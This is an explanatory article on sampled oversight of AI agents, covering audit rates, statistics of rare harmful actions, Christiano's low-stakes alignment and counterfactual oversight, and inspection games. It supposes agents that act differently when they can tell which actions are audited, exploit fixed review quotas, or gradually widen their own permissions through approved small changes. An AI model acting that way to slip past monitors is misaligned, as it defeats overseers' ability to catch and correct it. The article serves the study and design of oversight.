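# Sampled oversight of AI systems and the rare, high-stakes failures it can miss

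## Why only some actions are reviewed, and how a harmful one gets through

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it run code, change files, send messages or place orders, often in many steps without waiting for instructions. Oversight of an agent means that someone examines what it does and can stop, reverse or correct it. Careful examination takes far longer than the action itself, so the operator of a busy agent can examine only a share of its actions, an arrangement called sampled oversight. A single disastrous action may be among those that nobody examined.

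### The overseer and the cost of a careful verdict

The overseer is the person, team or trusted process whose careful verdict on an action counts as correct. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose posts from the mid-2010s shaped much of the thinking on this subject, allowed the overseer to be any group of people. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post on Arbital, he even imagined a whole democracy in the role. That could work only if the verdict can arrive long after the decision.

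Judging an action well takes time because the overseer has to reconstruct what the system knew, what else it could have done and what will follow from its choice. Christiano told Kumar (*AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, 2016) that properly evaluating a decision a machine made in one second might take several hours. He compared the overseer to an amateur chess player trying to understand a stronger player's move. A few minutes with the board will not be enough, but a few hours might let her work through the alternatives.

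Agents give supervisors more to read. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list what a supervisor would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects, the inputs it passes to them, its changes of plan and its exchanges with other software components. Some of this material changes or disappears while the agent runs. The supervisor may be unable to find out even something as basic as why the agent dropped one plan for another.

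The timing of a review matters as much as its quality. In review before an action, the agent proposes a step and waits for approval. The overseer can prevent harm, but work stops until they answer, which creates pressure to answer quickly. In review after an action, the agent goes ahead and the overseer studies the record later. Nobody has to hurry, several people can confer, and the agent loses no time, but the overseer can no longer prevent that action.

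Many users of coding agents take a middle course, watching the agent work and interrupting it when needed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for approval of each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users switch to automatic approval of everything in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, interruptions rise from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they supervise rather than giving up supervision, though it grants that experienced users may bring harder tasks that need more correction. Either way, an interruption helps only if the problem becomes visible before the damage is complete.

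### A service that takes a million actions a day

Suppose an agent service takes 1,000,000 actions a day and a careful review of one action takes 10 minutes. Reviewing every action would take about 20,800 eight-hour shifts a day. The audit rate, written *q*, is the share of actions the overseer reviews. At *q* = 1%, the overseer reviews 10,000 actions a day and needs about 208 shifts, which a large company could staff.

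Suppose also that the harm rate, *p*, which is the share of actions that are seriously harmful, is one in a million. That means one seriously harmful action a day on average. If the overseer picks actions at random, the cost and coverage at different audit rates are as follows.

| Audit rate *q* | Actions reviewed per day | Eight-hour shifts per day | Harmful actions left unreviewed per day, on average |
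|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 20,833 | 0 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 2,083 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 208 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 21 | 0.999 |

Reviewing 1% of actions instead of all of them cuts both labour and coverage by 99%. Even if a careful verdict took one minute instead of ten, full review would still require more than 2,000 people a day.

### Unreviewed, too late, or misjudged

A harmful action can get through because nobody reviewed it, the review came too late, or the overseer misjudged it.

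The table shows the case where a harmful action is not reviewed. If 1% of actions are audited at random, any given harmful action has a 99% chance of escaping review, however skilled the overseer is.

Reviews can come too late because of latency, which is the time, or the number of further actions, between an action and the correction that results from its review. The example service takes nearly 700 actions a minute. Even if an overseer opens a case the moment it occurs, almost 7,000 more actions follow before the ten-minute review ends, and any of them may repeat the mistake. If the overseer reviews yesterday's records this morning, the number can approach a million before anyone starts to repair or retrain the system. When a single completed act causes the harm, such as publishing a customer's private records, a later review can identify the act but can't prevent the harm.

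Misjudgement has a different cause, and reviewing more actions can make it worse. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe reviewers who come to trust automated output too readily and who, after repeated requests, check less and less carefully until they approve by reflex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that Perplexity and Anthropic, two companies that build agents, each named this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability of confirmation prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two automated guards, one that sends a human five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight but can have the worse outcome, because the human stops looking.

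In the running example, 208 people carry out the 1% audit. If they had to review all one million actions instead, they would have six seconds for each. Every action would be reviewed, but the reviewers would misjudge some of them.

The main problem with sampled oversight is that some actions are reviewed too late or not at all. Reviewers would still misjudge some actions even if an operator could have every one reviewed, but that problem needs different remedies, such as better interfaces, limits on each reviewer's load and planted errors that test whether reviewers are paying attention. In the running example, a ten-minute review therefore counts as correct unless otherwise stated.

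### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether an unreviewed mistake matters depends on how much harm one mistake can do. Christiano's later essay *Low stakes alignment* defines a low-stakes setting as one in which no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour counts, and also gives a formal version of this definition. He averages over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. The operator can therefore let mistakes happen, learn from the ones that turn up and correct the system before the losses add up to serious harm.

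Suppose 2% of the example service's actions are needlessly curt replies to customers. That is 20,000 poor replies a day, and a 1% audit would include about 200 of them. The overseer would see the pattern on the first morning. Customers would get curt replies for a few more days while engineers adjusted the system, and the company would lose some goodwill.

A high-stakes failure is one in which a single action, or a few, does irreversible damage. An operator can learn very little about this risk from the system's average behavior. The example service avoids serious harm 99.9999% of the time but still causes it about once a day. If that harm is irreversible, finding one case in the audit and correcting the system does not help the people already hurt.

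Whether a failure is low-stakes or high-stakes depends on how quickly someone notices it as well as on the kind of action. A series of small unauthorised payments is a nuisance if someone notices within the hour, but may be ruinous if it runs for a month. Christiano's low-stakes condition therefore requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training process or take control of resources from people. He also warns that "low stakes" does not mean "safe". He argues that even in a world where every large change had to happen in thousands of tiny steps, AI could still cause a great deal of trouble if people did not understand the steps.

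Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers of its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, the example service would take 8,000 irreversible actions a day. Most would be harmless, like Anthropic's own example of an email to a customer. The estimate is limited because Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls and judged each one in isolation. The count would therefore not include a series of individually reversible steps that together did lasting damage.

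### From a cleaning robot to agents that write code

The problem predates today's agents. In the mid-2010s Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received support from the non-profit Future of Life Institute for a project he called counterfactual human oversight. According to Kumar, he wanted a middle course between involving a human in each decision, which becomes more limiting and expensive as AI improves, and letting a system pursue its goal with no oversight. The system's behaviour would depend on what a human operator would have done if consulted.

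*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) called this difficulty scalable oversight and described it in the form that most later work has adopted. A designer may know how to judge a system's behaviour, for example by asking a person about a given situation, but find it impractical to do so often. The system then has to generalise from a few judged cases, and may do so badly. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray phones. It could ask people whether they had lost anything, but only occasionally. Its designers might really care about how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for several hours, but during training they would have to rely on something like whether any dirt is visible.

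"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a remedy that combines a few careful evaluations with frequent approximate ones that take less effort. In one version, the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but must learn to do well on all of them. A footnote credits much of the discussion of this version to an informal essay by one of the paper's authors.

The paper deals mainly with training, where the danger of sparse evaluation is that the system learns the wrong lesson. Deployment adds a second danger, because an unevaluated action still affects the world. The paper discusses single disastrous actions separately, under "safe exploration", with the example of a robot that tries a wet mop on an electrical socket. A deployed agent combines the two problems, because few of its actions are evaluated and a single one could be disastrous.

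Software development shows what happens to review when agents multiply the work. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague examines before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. Output per developer nearly doubled after ten months. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

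The same study found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, or in repairs after merging. This counts in favour of the new arrangement and is consistent with ordinary, low-stakes defects staying at an acceptable level. It is much weaker evidence about rare and severe flaws, since a handful of those would barely change either measure.

Automating more of the review also does not clearly relieve the people involved. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24. Developers described a heavier burden, fatigue, and reviews that became shallow or did not happen. Those who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. These are self-reports from a single company, and a correlation cannot settle whether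 the tools help, but the finding casts doubt on the hope that AI review alone will close the gap.

Outside coding, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because the classifier sometimes mislabeled calls as having human involvement. The company suggests one possible reason for the difference: approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Long, complicated tasks may therefore get the least supervision, and mistakes in them are also harder to trace.

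### Three responses

One response is the random audit, in which the overseer reviews a random subset of actions, selected after the system has decided what to do. Christiano argued in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also on Arbital, that if the system cannot predict which actions will be reviewed, those actions will not differ noticeably from the others, so good behaviour in the reviewed cases is evidence about the rest.

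A second approach is to predict the overseer's verdict on every action, including those the overseer never sees, and let the system act on the prediction. The overseer still judges a few real cases, which serve as training data for the predictions. The approach is only as reliable as its predictions for actions unlike any the overseer has judged.

The remaining response is to run an automated check that uses little compute, such as a classifier or a smaller AI model, on all million actions and pass the suspicious ones to the overseer. The check covers every action and can run before an action takes effect, but it will miss some harmful actions and flag some harmless ones.

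## What a random sample can show about rare events

On about 99 days out of 100, the 1% random audit at the example service contains no seriously harmful action, so the overseer has to draw conclusions from clean samples, which rule out much less than one might expect.

### The chance of seeing a harmful action

If the overseer picks one action at random, the chance that it is harmless is 1 − *p*. If the overseer picks *n* actions and the harm rate stays constant, the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one harmful action is therefore

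1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is small and *n* is large, 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ gives almost the same answer. Here *np* is the expected count, the average number of harmful actions in a sample of this size. These are the figures for the example service when *p* is one in a million and *q* is 1%.

| Days of auditing | Actions audited | Expected count in the sample | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
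| 30 | 300,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300 | 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 460 | 4,600,000 | 4.6 | 99% |

After 100 days the overseer has audited a million actions. Samples of that size contain one harmful action on average, but some contain two or three, and 37% contain none.

Waymo (2026) estimated that typical human drivers covering the 5.4 million miles its driverless taxis drove in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The taxis had none, which Waymo lists as a 100% reduction. But a fleet as dangerous as those human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. Waymo's Atlanta results for airbag and injury crashes, which are more common, are statistically significant.

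### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose *n* audits find no harm. By convention, statisticians rule out any harm rate *p* at which such a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is called the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

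If a day's 10,000 audits find no harmful actions, the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions is therefore 3 in 10,000, or 300 a day. As a check, if 300 of the day's actions were harmful and each had a 99% chance of escaping the audit, the audit would miss all 300 about 5% of the time.

To bring the bound down to one in a million, the overseer needs 3 million clean audits, which take 300 days and about 62,500 eight-hour shifts. A system that only just meets the target would have a 95% chance of failing this test by taking at least one harmful action in those audits. Even a system ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. If one harmful action turns up, the overseer needs about 4.7 million audits in total to support the same claim.

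The 95% is how often the method would catch a system worse than the bound, not the probability that this system is safe. Calculating that probability requires stating what one believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for an observer with no prior opinion. After a period without failure, this observer should give even odds that the system will run equally long again before it fails, so thirty clean days of audits would justify even odds on another thirty.

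Both calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. Strigini made this explicit in a comment on self-driving cars, quoted on a mailing list for safety engineers (Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). The assumption is hard to meet for AI agents. An operator that replaces the underlying model every few months will never complete 300 days of audits on one system. The operator can apply evidence from the old model to the new one only if it has a separate reason to think the new one is no worse.

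### How much harm comes before the first sighting

If each harmful action has a probability *q* of being audited, the first one audited is, on average, number 1/*q*. At a 1% audit rate, about 99 harmful actions on average go unreviewed before the overseer sees one. If one harmful action occurs each day, the chance that the audit misses all of them is about 74% over a month and 2.6% over a year.

About 99 harmful actions would come before the first sighting, whatever the harm rate. If the service caused ten harmful actions a day, the overseer would wait about ten days for that sighting. If it caused one every ten days, the wait would be nearly three years. Only a higher audit rate reduces the number of harmful actions that come before discovery, which is 9 at *q* = 10% and 999 at *q* = 0.1%.

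The average wait before a random audit includes a harmful action is irrelevant when the failure happens only once and cannot be undone. To have a 95% chance of including that action in the same day's audit, the overseer must review 95% of the day's actions.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every harmful action in the sample. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer recognises as harmful when checking them. A harmful action is detected only if the audit includes it and the reviewer recognises it, which happens with probability *q* × *s*. If reviewers recognise half of the harmful actions they see, a 1% audit is no better than a 0.5% audit with perfect reviewers. About 199 harmful actions go undetected before the first discovery, and bounding the harm rate at one in a million takes 6 million clean audits instead of 3 million.

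If each review took five minutes instead of ten, the same 208 people could audit 2% of actions instead of 1%. They would find more harm only if their sensitivity stayed above half its former level.

An average sensitivity can also hide a type of failure that reviewers never recognise. Suppose they always recognise a deleted database but never a well-disguised security flaw. They will never report the flaw, however many actions they audit, so a clean record is no evidence that it is absent. Sampling theory does not cover this risk. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors, similarly states that evaluating a sample, strictly speaking, concerns only whether errors are likely to appear in it in proportion, not how the auditor treats them.

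### Why the average loss is unstable

An operator who estimates the average loss per action instead of counting rare disasters has the same problem if a few actions account for nearly all the loss.

Suppose each of the service's 20,000 curt replies a day costs it $1 in goodwill, and its one seriously harmful action a day costs $1 million. The true loss is $1,020,000 a day. On a typical day the audit includes about 200 curt replies and no harmful action, so multiplying the audited loss by 100 gives an estimate of $20,000. About one day in a hundred, the audit includes the harmful action and the estimate jumps to roughly $100 million. The estimate is therefore about 50 times too low on most days and about 100 times too high on the rest, though the errors would average out over thousands of days.

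The usual margin of error adds to the problem because the overseer calculates it from the same sample. On a typical day, it would put the loss between about $17,000 and $23,000, a range that looks precise but leaves out 98% of the loss.

Financial auditors know this difficulty well. According to a National Academies study of audit statistics, only a small percentage of items in a set of accounts may contain errors, and an audit sample may show few errors or none. Standard formulas for the margin of error work poorly on such samples because they estimate the spread of losses from only the losses found in the sample.

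### The same limit in other fields

Engineers met this limit decades ago in software that controls aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

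They also asked whether engineers could test a program, fix each bug and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the twenty-third bug would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Early on, the total test time was about 22 times the program's average running time between failures at that point. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times. Engineers find and remove frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are the ones that testing is least likely to reveal.

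Littlewood and Strigini quote the certification guidance for civil aircraft software, which sets no numerical limit on software errors because the available methods did not give results that deserved enough confidence. The guidance instead recommends good development practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini think provide far less assurance than is needed.

For self-driving cars, the relevant rate is that of human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to support three claims about their safety.

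| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after driving with no such event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20% better than the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

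The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a failure rate to within 20% requires about 96 observed failures in any field. The example service would need 96 million audits, or about 26 years, to find 96 harmful actions.

Waymo reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. A fleet with the national human death rate would cover that distance without a death about 9% of the time, so even a record with no deaths would not show with 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is lower. That would take 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has much stronger evidence on more frequent events. By its own figures, it had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

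An agent operator could likewise count lesser failures, such as attempts to open files the agent had no permission to read. The count would grow quickly, but using it as evidence about disasters would require assuming that minor and major failures have the same causes.

Financial auditors use the same arithmetic in discovery sampling, where it works well because they usually test for much higher error rates. As AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* explains, the auditor chooses a confidence level and the lowest error rate that would be unacceptable. If a large enough sample contains no errors, the auditor assumes that the true rate is below that limit. At 95% confidence, a limit of 1% requires 299 error-free items, a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995, and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million.

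IRMI's *Efficient Samples for Control and Audit* adds two conditions: errors must be spread randomly through the items, and the auditor must be lucky enough to find none. The second is a serious obstacle for an operator whose system occasionally causes harm.

### What can reduce the sample

All these figures are based only on the system's observed record. Operators usually have other evidence, which can reduce the number of audits they need. But using each kind of evidence requires an assumption that the audits cannot check.

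Prior knowledge is one such source. An operator may have good reason to expect a system to be safe because earlier versions were safe or because its development methods are sound. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and engineers have seen it run for a thousand hours without one. To conclude that the system meets this requirement, an observer must have believed before the test that it had at least about a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief.

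A good track record supports such a belief only modestly. If a developer's last ten systems all met their safety target, and one starts with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. That leaves about an 8% chance of failure, even if the new system resembles the old ones in every way that matters. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no accepted measure of similarity between software products.

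A second source of evidence is the system's structure. Butler and Finelli describe three versions of a program, each written by a separate team, that vote on every output. Engineers can establish by testing that each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two or more of them fail together only about three times in a trillion runs, a rate too low to demonstrate by testing the whole system.

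The saving depends entirely on failures being independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. It is also impractical to confirm independence at very low failure rates, because shared failures could be common enough to matter and still not appear in a hundred years of testing.

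The same caution applies to human reviewers. If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions, together they miss 1% only if their mistakes are unrelated. An action that looks harmless to one reviewer may well look harmless to the other.

Accelerated testing is the most attractive option for AI agents, because a developer can run many copies in simulation. Butler and Finelli show that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, while a system that handles one input a day needs 1.3 years. Acceleration helps only if tests run much faster than real use and someone can judge the results just as quickly.

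An agent service meets the first condition but not the second. Simulation can produce 3 million actions in a few hours, but judging them at ten minutes each would take the overseer 62,500 shifts. The simulated tasks must also resemble real ones, including the unusual ones that lead to disaster. Testers can reduce the number of judgements by concentrating on likely failures and correcting the estimate for this, as in importance sampling. Operators can focus audits on actions with high risk scores. Both methods require some knowledge of where failures are likely.

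The remaining option is to require less reliability from the system. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

Suppose the example service had a separate safeguard that stopped 99% of harmful actions. The operator could then meet a target of one in a million by showing that the agent attempts harm no more than once in 10,000 actions. That takes 30,000 clean audits, or three days instead of 300. The calculation holds only if the safeguard stops 99% of the harmful actions this agent attempts, including kinds the safeguard's designers did not foresee.

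## How audited cases correct and deter bad decisions

Audits can correct and deter bad decisions as well as estimate a harm rate. When the overseer finds a bad decision, the operator can use the verdict to retrain the system not to make decisions of that kind. If a bad verdict also brings the system a penalty, the prospect of an audit may keep it from making the decision at all. Deterrence matters more for high-stakes failures because it could prevent even the first one, whereas correction starts only after an audit has found a bad decision. But deterrence depends on the system's expectations and goals.

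### Turning verdicts into training data

Developers usually collect and label examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. In his Arbital post on counterfactual oversight and training data, Christiano lists two familiar problems with this sequence. Circumstances change after deployment, so the examples gradually become less relevant. The examples may also contain coincidences that do not hold in use. If every fraudulent refund request in the example service's training records happened to come from a new customer, the service might learn to approve any request from an existing customer, fraudulent or not.

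Counterfactual oversight deals with both problems by drawing the training examples from the system's actual work. The example service would use it as follows.

1. A request arrives and the agent decides what to do.
2. A random number generator then selects the case for review with a probability of 1%.
3. If the generator selects the case, the overseer examines the decision and rates it.
4. Training uses the rating to adjust the agent, which goes on to handle new requests.

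Christiano argues that the reviewed cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest. Every case has the same 1% chance of review when the agent decides, so an agent that behaved well only under review would have to predict the output of the random number generator.

The guarantee fails if the agent can see anything that distinguishes audited cases from the rest. This could happen if an operator marks a request for audit before the agent reads it, or audits only large customers. Christiano would be surprised if preventing this ever required a cryptographically secure random number generator, and he expects simpler methods to be enough for most purposes. He values the scheme mainly because it shows that a robust solution exists with tolerable overhead.

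A sophisticated system can learn a good deal from cases without ratings. More speculatively, Christiano expects that under counterfactual oversight such a system would need about as much data as one that used no ratings at all. If he is right, a shortage of careful ratings need not limit the system's ordinary competence. He gives no experiment to support this.

All of this concerns average behaviour. If 2% of the service's actions are curt replies, their share of 10,000 audited actions will fall between about 1.7% and 2.3% on 95 days out of 100, so curt replies cannot be rare in the audit and common elsewhere. But the audit almost always misses the one seriously harmful action a day, which leaves no rating of it to use in training. One action in a million also doesn't noticeably change any average.

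### A limit on what a learning system can lose

Christiano's formal definition of a low-stakes setting puts a number on how much a system may lose while it learns. The definition uses three quantities:

- *T* is the number of decisions.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that one decision can cost. It is the largest possible difference in value between two choices at the same moment, assuming that the system decides perfectly ever after.
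- *k* is the latency, counted in decisions. By the time the system makes decision number *t* + *k*, training has used all the data up to decision *t*.

An aligned system always decides as its overseers would want on reflection. The goal is a total value that falls short of the aligned system's by at most a fixed constant times ρ*k*√*T*. Learning theorists call this shortfall regret.

The purpose of assuming perfect decisions afterward is to attribute lasting damage to the decision that caused it. If the agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records, later good decisions can't restore them, so the whole loss counts against the deletion. An irreversible action can therefore make ρ very large.

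Counting lasting damage as part of the loss from the decision that caused it also makes the regret bound fairly simple to prove, because the total regret is then the sum of the losses from individual decisions. If three decisions lead to losses of 2, 0 and 1 units compared with what the aligned system would have chosen, the regret is 3. The remaining step is to show that the individual losses shrink as the system learns.

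Christiano relies here on a known result about stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which adjusts a system slightly after each example in the direction that would have reduced its error. On suitable problems, the losses over *T* examples add up to at most the order of √*T*. This is roughly because an estimate based on *t* noisy examples typically has an error proportional to 1/√*t*, and the sum of those errors over *T* decisions is roughly proportional to √*T*. The total loss keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision falls towards zero.

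Suppose each of the service's million daily decisions is worth 1 unit, for a total of 1,000,000 units. Ignoring constants, the bound for one day is as follows.

| Most one decision can cost (ρ) | Latency in decisions (*k*) | Bound on the day's loss (ρ*k*√*T*) | Share of the day's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 times the total |
| 1 | 7,000 | 7,000,000 | 7 times the total |

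If no decision can lose more than 1 unit of value and training is immediate, the service loses at most about a thousandth of its value. But if a single decision can destroy everything, the bound on the loss is a thousand times the service's total value, which makes it useless as a limit. This is true even when the stakes of every other decision are low, because ρ is a maximum. If 999,999 decisions can lose at most 1 unit each and the remaining one can lose a million, ρ is a million.

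The last row of the table uses a latency of about 7,000 actions, which corresponds to a ten-minute review. No single decision is dangerous here, but the bound doesn't limit the loss for that day. It does so only after about 49 million decisions, or 49 days. This is a worst case, and a real system would probably do much better. But an operator who wants the guarantee has to keep the product of ρ and *k* small, for example by capping the payments an agent can make or by retraining it more often.

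### Weak points in the argument

The square-root result applies to convex losses. A loss function measures how wrong a system's outputs are at each setting of its parameters. If the function is convex, its graph is shaped like a bowl, and small steps downhill lead to the lowest point. A neural network's loss function has many hollows, and training may settle in one far from the lowest, so no theorem of this kind limits the regret.

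Christiano acknowledged the gap and gave reasons to think it does not matter much. If training cannot find the best setting, this hurts aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the sensible comparison is with the best system that training could find. Anyone who proposes an alignment method also has to explain why an aligned system is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that explanation would provide most of what is needed to support the bound. He thought the experiments he knew of broadly fit the theory and said he would revise his view if others did not. It is therefore reasonable to expect the bound to hold for neural networks, though this has not been proved.

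The argument also assumes that the overseer can calculate the exact value of every decision. Christiano concedes that nobody can, because the best choice may depend on facts that become known only years later. He settles for a system that does as well as the aligned one in expectation, given what people know at the time.

This matters for his warning that many small decisions can add up to a disaster. Suppose the agent makes 5,000 small changes to its own permissions over a year, each with a plausible reason. An overseer who cannot see where the changes lead will rate each one as harmless, and training will encourage more of them. Regret measured by those ratings stays low all year. A higher audit rate would not help, because the overseer would just approve a larger share of the changes.

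### Why one mistake can mean a hundred bad decisions

The formal definition lets the system learn from all its data, but under a 1% audit it receives ratings on only one decision in a hundred. Christiano works out the effect of this in *Handling adversarial errors*. Many learning methods guarantee that the system will make no more than a certain number of mistakes, but a bad decision counts as a mistake only if it leads to a worse rating. On average, 99 bad decisions go unrated before one receives a bad rating that the system can learn from. A guarantee of at most ten mistakes therefore allows about 1,000 bad decisions.

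Even this assumes that one bad rating is enough to change the system's behaviour. If training needs five, the system will make about 500 bad decisions before it changes. If the developer trains the system for a month and then releases a version that no longer learns, it may repeat the same error for as long as it runs.

A limit on the number of mistakes also doesn't control when they happen. The system may handle ordinary requests well for months, then make its next mistake the first time a customer asks it to move an entire database. Christiano calls errors adversarial when one has to allow for them at the worst possible moment. He thinks a safe design should withstand a few of them, partly because a design that fails under badly timed errors often has some other undiscovered flaw, such as training data that leave out important cases.

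Christiano illustrates such a flaw with an AI system that must say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer without counting the primes, the overseer also asks about the ranges 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and gives the system a good rating if the three answers are consistent. The overseer then picks one of the two ranges at random, splits it in the same way, and continues until one number remains, after about 13 rounds. The system states whether that number is prime, and the overseer checks the statement by hand. If the system never made an error in any of these checks, all its answers would have to be right.

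Now suppose the system's only false belief is that 1 is prime. There are 550 primes up to 4,000 and 457 between 4,001 and 8,000, which makes 1,007, so the correct answer is "odd". The system counts 551 in the lower range and 457 in the upper, so it answers "odd" for each range and "even" for the whole. Two odd numbers add up to an even one, so the answers are consistent and the system earns a good rating for a wrong answer. The same happens in every smaller range that contains 1. Only a check of the number 1 itself would expose the error, and by Christiano's figures the overseer's random path ends there once in 8,000 tries. On average, the system gives about 8,000 wrong answers before it learns that 1 is not prime.

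The overseer in this example reviews every answer, so the audit rate appears to be 100%, but the rate for the one step that decides the outcome is 0.0125%. Similarly, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a long agent task, confirms that the parts are consistent and examines two or three steps closely can miss an early mistake. If the agent began by misreading which files it was allowed to change, everything it did afterwards may be correct given that misreading.

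Christiano concludes that oversight needs a way to focus on the cases most likely to surprise. In a follow-up, *Handling errors with arguments*, he proposes having several AI systems compete, and argues that this would lead to good behaviour if each met a suitable guarantee about learning as it goes.

### When the prospect of an audit deters

Correction always needs at least one bad decision to work on. Deterrence does not, if the one who decides expects to lose more from an audit than the decision would bring in. Suppose a bad action brings a gain *G* and the overseer imposes a penalty *P* whenever an audit reveals it. The action does not pay if

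*q* × *P* > *G*

At an audit rate of 1%, the penalty for a bad action has to be more than 100 times the gain to deter it. At 0.1%, it has to be more than 1,000 times the gain. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad actions, the required penalty doubles, to 200 times the gain at a 1% audit rate. If they also mistake 10% of harmless actions for bad ones, behaving well does less to reduce the chance of a penalty, so the penalty has to be more than 250 times the gain.

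These multiples are hard to reach for an overseer who gives ratings on a fixed scale. If ratings run from 0 to 10, the largest possible penalty is 10 points. Auditing 1% of cases then deters only actions that gain the system less than 0.1 points.

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they began to analyse how to verify arms control agreements. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the work that followed, including applications to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources monitors an inspectee who may gain by breaking the rules. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector wants above all to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as surely and as soon as possible.

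*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has to spread a few inspections over a longer series of periods while the inspectee watches. In a small case, there are two days and one inspection, and the inspectee gains 1 unit from a successful violation but loses 1 unit if caught. Always inspecting on the first day would leave the second free for cheating, so the inspector has to randomise. The best plan is to inspect on the first day with probability one third and otherwise on the second.

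Against this plan, a violation on the first day succeeds two times out of three and earns one third of a unit on average. If the inspectee waits, one time in three the inspector will have already come, and the inspectee can violate safely on the second day. The other two times, the inspectee does best to obey on the second day and earn nothing. Waiting therefore also earns one third of a unit on average, so neither day is better for the inspectee.

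The example shows a weakness of fixed quotas. If the overseer reviews exactly 10,000 actions a day and the agent can tell when a review takes place, the agent will know after the last one that it won't be reviewed again that day. Giving every action a separate 1% chance of review avoids this problem, as does hiding the reviews from the agent.

Von Stengel also considers the case where detection ends the game but carries no further penalty. The inspector should then use a plain random audit, in which every possible set of inspection times is equally likely. The inspectee can't predict these inspections, but with 10,000 of them over 1,000,000 periods, a single planned violation still succeeds 99% of the time, so deterrence has to come from the penalty.

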